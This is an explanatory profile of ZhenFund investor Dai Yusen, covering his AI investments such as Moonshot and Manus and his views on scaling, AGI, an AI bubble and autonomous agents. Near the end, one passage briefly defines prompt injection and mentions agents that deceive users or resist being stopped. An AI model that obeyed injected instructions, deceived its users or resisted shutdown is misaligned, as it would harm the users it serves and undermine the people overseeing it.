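# Dai Yusen of ZhenFund: his public views on AGI and AI agents

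## Who is Dai Yusen, and what has ZhenFund backed in AI?

Dai Yusen (戴雨森) is a Chinese venture capitalist and a managing partner of ZhenFund, a Beijing firm that invests in companies at or near their founding. Its AI investments include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Manus, a start-up that Meta bought in December 2025 before the Chinese government ordered Meta to give it up. Dai often talks about AI at length, mostly on Chinese podcasts. He discusses how far the models will improve, whether they lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people), what AI can do without supervision, and where a small company can still make money.

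### From Jumei to ZhenFund

At 22, Dai left Stanford and returned to China to start a business with a partner. On ZhenFund's team page, he says they met many well-known venture capitalists and all of them said no except Bob Xu, who invested $200,000. Their first project failed within six months. With RMB 300,000 left, they launched Jumei, an online retailer that grew to RMB 10 billion in annual revenue. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2014 at a value of $4 billion, then lost 90% of that value. Dai joined ZhenFund in 2017 and says he did so because Xu had supported him through those years.

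Xu had made his money as a co-founder of New Oriental, an English tutoring school that also listed in New York. He set up ZhenFund in 2011 with Victor Wang, another New Oriental co-founder, and Anna Fang. Fang later made one of the firm's best-known investments, in the social app Xiaohongshu. The team page is meant to attract founders, so it is probably somewhat polished, but it does include figures showing the collapse of Jumei's share price.

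### How an early-stage fund makes its money

An early-stage fund buys a small share of a company that has few customers and sometimes no product. It gets its money back only if someone later buys the shares in an acquisition, on a stock exchange or in a private sale to another investor, and most start-ups never reach that point.

Suppose a hypothetical fund invests $2 million in each of fifty start-ups. Thirty fail outright, fifteen return the money invested, and four return it fivefold. The fund has now got back $70 million of the $100 million it invested. If the fiftieth company ends up worth $10 billion, and later share issues have diluted the fund's holding to 4%, that holding is worth $400 million and the fund has done very well. Passing on that company would have meant missing out on $400 million, while each failed investment lost only $2 million.

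An investor in that position has good reason to move early and to worry more about missing a good company than about backing a bad one. Dai reasoned this way in early 2023, when ChatGPT had set off a rush among Chinese investors. The journalist Liu Yanqiu (刘燕秋), in *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?* ("Can ChatGPT bring tech investing back from the dead?"), described ZhenFund's attitude as "All-in". Dai had told an internal meeting that when Steve Jobs released the first iPhone, no venture fund could have had too many people looking at mobile start-ups. Liu asked him whether Wang Huiwen, a former senior executive of the delivery company Meituan, had come to AI too late. Dai answered that nobody would call someone late for starting two months after the iPhone came out, and that AI was in the first two months of a cycle of ten to twenty years.

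By then Wang had pledges of more than $300 million for a Chinese rival to OpenAI. ZhenFund lists Wang among the founders Dai has backed. Wang withdrew within months because of ill health, and Meituan bought the start-up in mid-2023.

### The AI portfolio

ZhenFund was investing in AI well before ChatGPT. The portfolio in ZhenFund's *ZhenCraft Review* (2024) includes Yitu, DeepGlint and Intellifusion, whose businesses developed around image and face recognition, and XtalPi, which applies computing to drug discovery. Dai told Liu that face recognition had mainly been sold to organisations, and that ordinary people had little chance to try it themselves. They could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney directly.

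The newer companies either build large language models or build products on them. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and suppliers usually charge by the token. In pre-training, the first stage, the model practises predicting that text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. Moonshot trains its own models this way. Manus belongs to the application layer, which consists of products built on models. When it launched, its chief scientist said it ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

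Several partners share ZhenFund's AI investing. The firm's team page doesn't date its investments, so the last column of this table gives the earliest date for which a dated source lists ZhenFund as a backer. The investment itself may be much older.

| Company | What it makes | Partner credited | ZhenFund a backer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | The Kimi language models and chatbot | Dai Yusen | March 2024 |
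| Genspark | An AI tool for research and office work | Dai Yusen | December 2025 |
| YouWare | A tool for making web apps from plain-language requests | Dai Yusen | No date |
| vLLM | Open-source software for running language models efficiently | Dai Yusen | No date |
| Manus | A general-purpose AI agent | Yuan Liu | March 2025 |
| HeyGen | AI-generated video | Emma Yin | December 2025 |
| Opus Clip | A tool that cuts long videos into short clips | Emma Yin | December 2025 |

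Outside AI, Dai's list includes the home-fragrance brand ToSummer, the video game *Party Animals* and the rocket company Orienspace. Yuan Liu's list includes the self-driving company Momenta, and Emma Yin's includes Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

ZhenFund says explicitly that Yuan Liu wrote the first cheque for Manus. In *年终总结2* (2025), the year-end episode of the technology podcast What's Next (科技早知道), the host called Manus Dai's "star company" and described him as a very early investor in it. Dai did not object, but he spoke of what "we" had invested in. Manus is therefore evidence of the firm's judgement and only indirectly of Dai's own, for which Moonshot is better evidence.

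### Moonshot and Manus in late 2026

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after studying AI at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which outsiders can download and run themselves. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, was $300 million in June 2026, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said a new funding round valued the company at $30 billion.

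Kitson (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* that by October Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion and was aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. To qualify, it had to move its legal home from an offshore jurisdiction to China, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The valuation was more than 160 times the June revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect very fast growth. ZhenFund's gain is still unrealized unless it has already sold shares privately.

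Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it released a preview of Manus, an agent that works out the steps towards a user's goal, such as screening CVs or planning a trip, and carries them out. Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025), in *China’s Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*, found early users divided. Some thought it as good as anything on the market, while others complained of crashes and factual mistakes, and an engineering professor at Duke University called it "a half-finished product". By then, Butterfly Effect had raised a little over $10 million from investors including ZhenFund and HongShan (HSG, formerly Sequoia China).

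The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in April 2025 that valued Manus at $500 million, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China that summer. At the end of the year, the company reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, growing by 20% a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

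Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for around $2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would look into the deal (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). In March the authorities barred Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao from leaving the country (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued a one-line order prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and telling the parties to withdraw from the transaction (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

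The law firm O'Melveny (2026) wrote that the order was made on national security grounds and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) repeats Meta's position that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". An early-stage fund can normally treat its gain as certain once a sale is complete, but here the state reversed the sale four months later.

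In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that ZhenFund, HSG and Tencent were taking part in a plan to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August it told some users that it would delete all the data they had generated since Meta took over on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was running independently again under its founders by early September, but did not give the terms of the separation. It is therefore unclear how much of Manus ZhenFund now owns or what it paid.

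### Where Dai has stated his views

His main public statements on AI, in order:

- About February 2023: the interview with Liu Yanqiu. The article has no clear date, but it cites figures that UBS published that February and looks ahead to the release of ChatGPT's programming interface, which came on 1 March. Liu also interviewed Ji Yichao, two years before Ji helped to launch Manus.
- 9 March 2024: a ZhenFund salon in Beijing on AI agents, for about fifty researchers and practitioners. Dai spoke alongside Hu Yichuan of the automation company Laiye and Tan Xu of Microsoft Research Asia.
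- May 2024: the recording of a podcast with AI 科技评论, a Chinese outlet that covers AI research and business.
- 2025: Google Cloud's report on AI start-ups, in which Dai appears among the investors.
- 14 December 2025: a conversation with the podcaster Koji Yang, 此话当真's *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025), which names 2026 "The Year of R", for return, research and remember.
- 31 December 2025: the What's Next episode, ninety minutes on the past year and the next one.
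- About May 2026: a long interview whose host and exact date remain uncertain. Yopedia's *Dai Yusen's AI investment and ecosystem analysis* appears to be a summary of it.

The list of Dai's appearances certainly has gaps. He mentioned on What's Next that he had already discussed research, one of the Rs, on two earlier podcasts, so at least one more recording from that period exists. The list also has nothing from the second half of 2026, the months of Kimi K3 and Manus's return. Dai has often spoken publicly, so this may be because Chinese podcasts are hard to search.

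A bigger problem is that much of the record consists of machine transcripts and machine summaries of long, fast conversations. Software transcribed the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as "Andrew Capacity" on What's Next and Genspark as "James Park", and it rendered whole stretches of Chinese as meaningless English. In the summary of the 2026 interview, a company called "Antelope" with enormous token revenue is almost certainly Anthropic. Figures from this material are unreliable unless a second source also gives them.

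It can also be hard to tell which views are Dai's. The What's Next transcript has no speaker labels, and its host, who is building an AI browser and has firm opinions about agents, talks nearly as much as Dai. The short summary of the Koji Yang episode attributes the three Rs to ZhenFund, not to Dai by name, but his later remark about research ties the idea to him. Dai speaks Chinese on these podcasts, so English versions of his remarks are translations.

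Dai has a financial interest in many of the companies he discusses, and he discloses it openly. Near the start of the What's Next episode, he named Kimi, Manus, Genspark and HeyGen as portfolio companies. The host later remarked that Dai had "a certain bias" before asking whether Manus was a one-off. ZhenFund benefits when other investors value these companies more highly, and when founders who have heard Dai on a podcast come to him first. His interviews are also not always independent of ZhenFund, since Koji Yang is a venture partner there.

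Dai sometimes speaks against his own holdings. On the same episode, he recalled that at the end of 2024, when ZhenFund had already invested in Kimi, he thought Chinese model companies were far behind in chips, data and funding, and did not expect them to catch up as fast as they did. That admission deserves more weight than his praise of Manus, since ZhenFund was one of Manus's earliest backers.

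## What does he expect from scaling, AGI and the money spent on them?

AI companies have improved their models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power and data, either in training or while the model answers. In December 2025 Dai said on What's Next that scaling pre-training and reinforcement learning could still improve models a lot, but in increments and no longer in leaps like GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He thought researchers would probably need a breakthrough to reach AGI.

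He used "AGI" to mean AI that teaches itself, needs far fewer examples than today's models and keeps exploring and evolving. A model could do most office work well and still not meet that definition. The breakthrough he and others mention most often is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. A new employee who is told in March that one customer needs a special invoice still remembers it in April, but an ordinary language model can use that instruction later only if someone supplies it again or engineers include it in the next round of training.

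Dai was following several well-known researchers, among them OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had said that the years of scaling were over and the field was returning to research. The people who build China's models were more divided. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* is a transcript of a panel held on 10 January 2026. Tang Jie of the model company Zhipu was close to Dai's position. He said a company can raise its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 or 100, but if the model improves only slightly, the one or two billion dollars this costs are hard to justify. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, had said earlier that reinforcement learning was still in its early days and that nobody had scaled it fully. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought that models were already starting to teach themselves and that this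 would come gradually. His example was the coding tool Cursor, whose makers retrain on live user data every few hours. If Yao is right, continual learning could grow out of ordinary product work, and Dai's distinction between scaling and research matters much less.

Dai does not seem to have given a date for AGI. The closest he came on What's Next was to repeat what researchers in China had told him. The optimists expected a first sign of a new method within two years, and the cautious ones expected to wait longer. He also recalled that many people in 2023 were predicting AGI by 2027, but by late 2025 they were following ChatGPT's daily users month by month and asking about its advertising. He called this a shrinking of expectations, but he was describing other people's forecasts, not predicting that AGI will come after 2027.

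On What's Next, Dai explained two parts of his "Year of R" slogan, research and return. In the 此话当真 summary, the third part, "remember", refers to products that remember their users. Lin said that models in January could recall past events, but that it would take about another year before one felt like an old friend who understands without needing things explained again.

### Why he thinks new labs suit this research

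A new lab is a start-up funded mainly to look for new research methods, with no product at first. Dai's case for these labs is that OpenAI, Google and their Chinese rivals compete on benchmark scores, users and revenue, so they put most of their money and their best people into methods that already work. Dai had heard that researchers who want to try something quite different inside such a company are sidelined. At a new lab, they can choose the problem and don't have to release a model every few months. He named Reflection, Periodic and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as examples of new labs.

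Investors pay a lot for this freedom. In December, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that two Silicon Valley start-ups, working on world models (systems that predict how an environment will change) and on AI scientists, had reached valuations of $4 billion and $5 billion before they had full teams or websites. A new lab valued that highly has to make a very large discovery for its investors to do well, and they may start asking for products before it does.

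Dai became more guarded. According to Yopedia's summary of an interview he gave around May 2026, new labs are popular but don't appeal to every investor, and are more common in America, while Chinese investors favour robots and other hardware. One Chinese example followed in July, when Feng Ji, founder of the hedge fund 倍漾量化, announced Cosmic Dawn, a company that aims at AGI. According to 凤凰网's *中国量化大佬转身押注AGI，复刻DeepSeek创业路径* (2026), it will start with continual learning and with scaling while the model runs, and won't train a base model from scratch. It only partly fits Dai's description of a new lab, because the first step in Feng's plan is a product, an operating system for AI agents.

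### How he changed his mind about Chinese models

Dai was pessimistic about Chinese models at the end of 2024 because OpenAI had just released o1, a model that uses extra computing power to reason before it answers. This opened a second way to scale, and Dai feared that companies short of chips would struggle to follow.

Then DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and Kimi K2 came out in the middle of the year. He also named a model that the transcript renders as "Chain One", almost certainly Qianwen, the Chinese name of Qwen. He said Meta's Llama was still the leading open model at the start of the year, but Chinese models dominated that market by December. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) reports that Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said his firm relied heavily on Qwen because it was very good, fast and cheap.

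Dai gave several reasons for the surprise. The leading American models had improved steadily but without another leap, which gave followers time. Methods spread quickly, because researchers at DeepSeek or Kimi may well have been at university with researchers at the American labs. Followers also don't have to pay for the leaders' failed experiments. Chinese companies also used distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Dai accepted that this had helped a good deal, but he did not think it explained everything, because the Chinese teams had also found new ways to save computing power. His examples included Moonshot's work on the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model during training, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, or MLA.

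MLA saves memory. When a language model writes, it compares each new token with the earlier ones. To do this it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, with a separate pair for each of the many "heads" that make the comparison in parallel. If one layer of a model has 128 heads, and each key and each value is 128 numbers long, the layer has to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token, and a long document has many thousands of tokens. With MLA the layer stores a single compressed list of perhaps 512 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many in this example, from which the model can work out the keys and values for all the heads. (DeepSeek's design also stores a short extra key for the token's position.) The same chip can then serve more users or read longer documents, which is especially useful to a company that can't buy enough chips.

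Dai had noticed MLA by mid-2024, but o1 still worried him a few months later. So he had seen that Chinese teams could innovate, but underestimated how far their innovation would take them.

Some in China doubt that the gap has closed. Tang told the January panel that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", and Lin said that his side used nearly all its computing power to deliver current projects, while OpenAI could spare chips to explore. Their views are compatible with Dai's, because Chinese companies can lead the market for open models without matching the best closed ones. Dai's own views are in some tension, since he thinks Chinese companies caught up partly because nobody made a leap, but also that AGI needs one. If an American lab makes the leap and keeps the method secret for a year or two, the followers will lose the advantage he described.

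### What the money has to earn

Dai called 2026 the first big year for AI companies to hand in their homework. Until then, he said, investors had treated AI as research and not expected much revenue from it. By the end of 2025 the sums invested were so large that much of the new money came from investors who look at users and sales, and he thought the companies might not satisfy them in time. He still expected the long-run return to be very large. He cited Amara's law, that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

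In the 2026 interview he said that a company spends money on tokens, the tokens produce software, and the software then has to bring in more revenue, lower costs or raise profit. Suppose a firm spends $3 million a year on AI coding tools and its engineers deliver twice as many features. If customers pay no more than before and the firm cuts no other cost, its profit falls by $3 million. Dai's explanation is that writing code is often not what holds a company back, and ten times as much engineering capacity doesn't help much if nobody knows what to build.

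He also thinks companies will have to reorganise before they see the full benefit. Steam-powered factories arranged their machines around a central shaft, and electric motors brought their full benefit only once owners could rearrange the floor and run a production line. Dai thinks the equivalent change for AI may take a decade. Amazon and other large cloud companies are raising outside capital to build data centres, and the investors providing it won't want to wait that long.

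On What's Next he applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT subscriptions. He and the host put its monthly users at about a billion, of whom about 5% paid. At an illustrative price of $20 a month, the sum is:

1 billion users × 5% × $20 × 12 months = $12 billion a year

To double that, OpenAI would need to reach two billion users, get 10% of users to pay, or charge $40. It could also raise all three figures by about 26%. Dai saw difficulties with each. The first billion users were the easiest to win because they were the most interested in technology and in saving time. Google was competing hard with Gemini, so OpenAI had to protect its market share and could not push too many free users into paying. Average revenue per user also usually rises slowly.

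OpenAI has been more hopeful, projecting at least 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, according to The Information. At $20 a month each, they would bring in about $53 billion a year. But if only 5% of users paid, ChatGPT would need 4.4 billion users, more than half the world's population, so the projection depends on a much larger share paying.

Dai did not see advertising as an easy solution either. Online sellers spend a fairly stable share of their sales on advertising, so ChatGPT's ad revenue would mostly be money that now goes to Google, Meta and TikTok. He expected new money to come from AI doing work that nobody could do before.

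He also did not accept that people who use more tokens will pay more for them. Internet users move far more data than they did twenty years ago, but their monthly bills have not grown to match. His rule of thumb was that a company can charge by the token for the best model. A year later, the company can charge only a flat fee for the same quality. A year after that, an open model of that quality is almost free, and eventually one runs on the user's own device. On this view, a model company has to keep replacing its product just to hold its price. Cheap Chinese models make that harder, and Chatham House links their spread to the risk of an AI bubble in America.

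### The crash of 2000

Dai thinks the constant use of AI chips doesn't rule out a bubble, because share prices can collapse before unused capacity becomes obvious. Investors who doubt that there is a bubble often contrast these chips with the huge amounts of unneeded optical fibre that telecom companies laid during the internet boom. But share prices began to collapse in March 2000, when the companies were still building quickly, and the unused fibre became obvious later. Investors trade on what they expect, so anyone who waits to see idle chips before selling may find that the shares have already lost half their value.

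This is a good reply to one argument against a bubble, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Chips would be busy in the middle of a bubble and also in a boom that turns out to be justified. Dai did act on his worry by cutting his own shareholdings to a low level before the recording, though he had bought some back the previous week and held Tesla. He said he trades shares as an amateur and is not a long-term value investor, so his caution about share prices in 2026 is consistent with his enthusiasm for start-ups that may take ten years to mature.

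He distinguishes good bubbles from bad ones, an idea that seems to come from a book called *Boom*. In a good bubble, people believe that the future will be very different. Most of them are professionals who can afford to lose money, such as venture capitalists and entrepreneurs, and they leave useful inventions and infrastructure behind. In a bad bubble, people believe that the present will continue forever, for example that Chinese house prices will always rise or that American subprime borrowers will always repay. Those who lose most are often the people who least wanted to take a risk, and the bubble leaves nothing new behind.

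AI fits the first description better, though not perfectly. Model companies are now selling shares to the public, as Zhipu has done and Moonshot plans to do, so professional investors are no longer the only people who could lose money. Chips also go out of date much sooner than fibre. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $45 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and investors told Yicai Global that the bubble was still within acceptable limits (*Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*).

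### How the forecasts have fared

By about May 2026, Dai had conceded that he was wrong about part of OpenAI's revenue. Much as he had expected, subscriptions had grown more slowly and advertising had progressed less than the company hoped. But companies were spending far more on AI coding than he had foreseen, because new models could complete long programming tasks by themselves. According to Yopedia's summary, he had earlier forecast that OpenAI's revenue would decline. This is probably a mistake, since he had said on What's Next that the number of ChatGPT users and the share of them who paid would certainly rise, though with difficulty.

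Some news reports support the part he got right. CNBC reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, according to the show notes of adipod's *Why Models Over-Edit Your Code, Meta Keystroke Surveillance*, an episode from around the release of GPT-5.5. The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, apparently seven months later than OpenAI had planned.

Dai made his mistake about coding even though he already knew the relevant facts. He said on What's Next that he had stayed optimistic about AI shares in early 2025 because he could see how many tokens coding and agents would use. He also held that companies can charge by the token for the best models. Yet he based his estimate for OpenAI on users and monthly fees, and a business that pays by the token can spend hundreds of times what a subscriber does. By April 2026 coding was bringing the major players $2–2.5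 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to the summary of Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026). Anthropic, which had done especially well in coding, passed OpenAI's valuation in May when it reached $900 billion, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic’s $900B Valuation Beats OpenAI, Claude 4.8 Drops* (2026). Dai also added makers of memory, processors and other scarce hardware to his own portfolio.

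His claim that progress was slowing now looks wrong, even judging by his own later interview. By May, according to Yopedia's summary, agents could sustain long cycles of work that had previously broken down, so people could give them longer and more valuable tasks. Claude stood out in coding in January, but by May OpenAI's Codex was gaining more new users than Anthropic's Claude Code.

In December 2025 Dai expected only incremental progress, but within five months coding agents had improved enough to surprise him. He might answer that this is still not AGI by his definition. His view that AGI needs continual learning may still be right, because a model could write a large program without being able to learn something from a few examples and retain it.

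In the May interview he also argued that AI is good at problems that resemble what people have already written down, while truly new work, such as original jokes or new mathematical theories, remains human. That line is hard to draw, because a model that solves an open problem can't simply have copied the answer, even if people posed the question. Lin told the January panel that getting models to attempt such problems was a very meaningful direction.

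His question about returns is harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI together take 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to an undated headline in The Information. That revenue is customers' spending on AI, the first link in Dai's chain, and it doesn't show whether they earn the money back. Dai said in May that many companies that had used very many tokens in March had already cut down. Developer-First's *The AI Cost Reckoning* discusses similar claims, including one that Microsoft had cancelled internal licences for Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost. In September the Stanford professor Christopher Potts discussed "tokenflation" on TWIML AI Podcast's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026). The term refers to the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces.

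## What does he mean by an agent, and how far would he let one work alone?

Dai expects AI to deliver most of its value through agents. On What's Next, he said that every AI company now calls its product an agent, so he borrowed a stricter definition from self-driving cars.

Dai distinguishes agents from assistants by analogy with the levels of self-driving cars. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver can look away until the car signals for help. Similarly, a Level 2 AI is an assistant for someone who is still paying attention. A Level 3 AI is an agent that takes a goal, plans how to reach it, carries out the steps, checks whether they worked and changes the plan if they didn't. The user can do something else in the meantime.

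Dai's own use of agents falls somewhere between the two. He said that Manus, Genspark or ChatGPT's Deep Research could give him a rough industry study, which once required an analyst, and that he then reviewed it himself.

This definition changes how an investor would measure success. Investors usually judge an app by its daily users and the time they spend in it. In Google Cloud's *一窥 AI 未来* (2025), a collection of advice from investors and founders, Dai said many people were looking for "the next ByteDance", but users had no more time to give, and he saw the big opportunity in productivity. In the interview of about May 2026, according to Yopedia, he said the key measure for an agent is how long it can keep completing valuable tasks.

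Suppose someone gives an agent five minutes of instructions and comes back six hours later to a finished market study. By time spent in the product, they are a poor customer, but they may pay far more than someone who watches videos for two hours a day. The study has to be right, though, and Dai had doubts about whether it would be.

### His doubts at the end of 2025

According to the summary of the 此话当真 episode, 2025 had proved to be the first year of agents, with Manus as an example. About two weeks later, on What's Next, Dai accepted Andrej Karpathy's view that agents will take a decade. He trusted Karpathy's judgement partly because Karpathy had worked on self-driving at Tesla.

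Dai's first doubt was about rare cases. Ten years earlier, he said, a driverless car could already manage a dozen miles without trouble. But at the end of 2025 Waymo still served fewer than ten cities, and Tesla's system still required drivers to watch the road. Language models have a similar problem. They produce their answers from probabilities, so some errors are unavoidable. They were known for miscounting the letters in a word and misjudging whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Developers could fix one mistake, but another would turn up. People don't make these mistakes, so it is hard to guess where the next one will be.

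He also doubted that agents could recover from their errors, which matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of success is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good:

0.999^100 ≈ 90%

If Dai hands in a report that an agent wrote, he is still responsible for it, including any errors that remain. He wondered whether organisations might one day hold people less responsible for work done by AI, and said this was a question of organisation and even culture as well as technology.

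His example was a report that is mostly right, with perhaps 5% of it wrong in places the reader can't identify. If the report makes 100 factual claims and five are false, checking every claim at three minutes each takes five hours. A reader who checks only 20 claims at random will on average find one of the false ones and miss four. The reader could also send the report out unchecked. Ten such reports would take fifty hours to check in full, and Dai thought that more output could overwhelm the people who have to check it.

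Other contributors to the Google Cloud report had similar worries. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs said a tool that is excellent 95% of the time and full of mistakes the rest is fatal for business use. Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, wanted people to check an agent's work at the key points, which helps if someone knows in advance where those points are.

The problem is much smaller for work that, unlike a market study, can be checked quickly. Jennifer Li of the venture firm a16z said coding had become one of the most mature uses of AI partly because programmers can quickly test whether the result works.

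Dai thought agents needed to be nearly as accurate as self-driving cars, because a bad business decision can also be very expensive. This seems too strict as a general rule. The host of What's Next pointed out that human assistants get bookings wrong too, and suggested that people might be more forgiving of an agent than of a car. Dai was relaxed about errors in cheap entertainment, such as AI-made comic dramas, where viewers don't much mind if a picture is inconsistent. It was probably Dai who questioned letting an agent buy things, since it would be spending money and might not be able to cancel the order. He added that people need help deciding what to buy, but placing the order takes them very little time.

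### The harness around the model

By mid-2026 Dai was putting more weight on the harness, the software around a model that supplies context, tools, memory and a working loop. Yopedia gives his comparison: the model is the processor and the harness is the operating system. A user can put a different model into the same harness, much as a computer maker can choose between Intel and AMD processors. (Another Chinese investor, Li Guangmi, thinks the model itself is the operating system.)

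Suppose a sales manager asks an agent why orders fell in March. The harness gives the model the sales records and any notes from earlier work. The model proposes a calculation, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that to choose the next step. This continues until the model has an answer or the harness stops the process, perhaps to ask the manager for permission.

Dai had made much of this argument in the Google Cloud report a year earlier. He said that AI products used to be like sashimi, where nearly everything depends on the fish, and were becoming more like Sichuan boiled fish, where the cooking and the other ingredients matter too. He divided an AI application into three layers:

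- The model, usually a general one that anybody can use.
- The context, which may be public (news and web pages), organisational (a company's internal documents) or personal (a user's habits and past conversations).
- The environment, meaning the tools with which the model can act on the outside world, and the feedback it gets from doing so.

He concluded that the "shell" was becoming more valuable. Critics had used that word to dismiss products that only wrapped someone else's model.

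A test by LangChain supports him. Wallstreetcn's *Understanding Harness Engineering in One Article* (2026) reports that a more sophisticated harness raised the pass rate on programming tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%. This cut failures by about 29%, though a third of the tasks still failed. LangChain sells tools for building agents, so it benefits from interest in harnesses.

Dai thinks the harness also collects unusually good data. It can record what the user wanted, what the agent tried, and which results the user accepted or corrected. A company can use these records to improve the product, which brings in more users and more data. People also spend a lot of time setting up a tool like Anthropic's Claude Code to suit their work, which gives them less reason to switch.

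A company can do all this without training a model. It needs good engineers and a sense of what users want, and it can buy whichever model works best. In the Google Cloud report, Manus's co-founder Xiao Hong compared such companies to Xiaomi and OPPO, which became large phone makers without making their own processors. But he warned that an application is most fragile when it relies on a single closed model, because the supplier can launch a rival product or cut off access.

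The model suppliers have already launched rival products. Two of Dai's main examples of a harness, Claude Code and Codex, come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which collect the same kind of data and use their own models. So his argument shows that an outsider can build a good harness, but not that it can keep its customers. ZhenFund, which holds stakes in Manus and Genspark, is betting that some outsiders can.

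### Agents that hire other agents

Dai expects the digital world to change around agents in three stages, according to Yopedia. Companies first make agents for people. Then they adapt the agents to software designed for people. Finally, they build a digital world for the agents.

When booking a flight, for example, a first-stage agent might suggest flights and leave the booking to the traveller. In the second stage, it clicks through the airline's website as a person would. On What's Next, Dai said large companies were labelling data to teach AI to use phones and computers in this way. In the third stage, the airline could send the agent prices and conditions directly and accept a payment, without needing to show it a website.

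Some founders are already planning for the last stage. 凤凰网 reports that Feng Ji's Cosmic Dawn is starting with an operating system for agents. The company wants to organise thousands of agents around a single goal and then build a network connecting intelligent systems worldwide, though so far this is only a plan.

Dai also imagines a market in which agents hire one another. As an agent collects its owner's knowledge and skills, it becomes different from other agents and therefore worth paying for. In his example, his agent hires podcaster Zhang Xiaojun's agent to help prepare an interview. A small part of the fee covers the tokens, and most pays for knowledge only Zhang's agent has. He also mentioned someone who already sells a slide-making skill through an agent.

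The market would create some awkward problems. If Dai's agent remembers what it learned from Zhang's, it won't need to hire that agent again, and it could sell the same advice to others for less. It would also be harder to decide who is responsible for wrong advice, since Dai could blame Zhang, the company that built either agent or the company that trained the model.

Dai has said very little in public about AI safety. In the 2026 interview, he mentioned security concerns about an open-source agent, almost certainly OpenClaw, though the summary calls it "OpenCloud". It runs on the user's computer, can read files and a calendar, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. He said this access makes large companies cautious, while start-ups can "move fast and break things".

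His part of the Google Cloud report doesn't discuss safety. Elsewhere in it, Jia Li of LiveX AI raises privacy and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. An agent that takes messages from unknown agents and can spend money would be an obvious target. Dai worries mostly about agents making ordinary mistakes and who pays for them. He doesn't seem to have discussed agents that deceive their users or resist being stopped.

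### Reorganising firms, and what happens to jobs

Dai uses the example of steam-powered factories to explain why he expects firms to change slowly even if agents improve quickly. A factory owner who only replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor still had to arrange the machines around the central shaft.

Giving every employee a chatbot without changing how the company works is like replacing the engine and keeping the shaft. According to Yopedia, Dai said that established companies struggle because AI can't access much of their data or the background to their decisions. New companies can use AI for management and programming from the start. Their staff also don't have to divide the work so strictly between interface designers, programmers and testers.

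华尔街见闻's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”* describes Bracket22, an investment firm consisting of Brian Kelly and four agents. One agent tests trading strategies, another studies price signals, a third challenges the reasoning behind each proposed investment, and the last coordinates the others. Kelly keeps the specialist agents apart so that they don't influence each other, and he makes the final decision himself. He estimates that his previous fund, with seven or eight employees, cost about $5 million a year to run, while the agents and computing cost $30,000 to $40,000.

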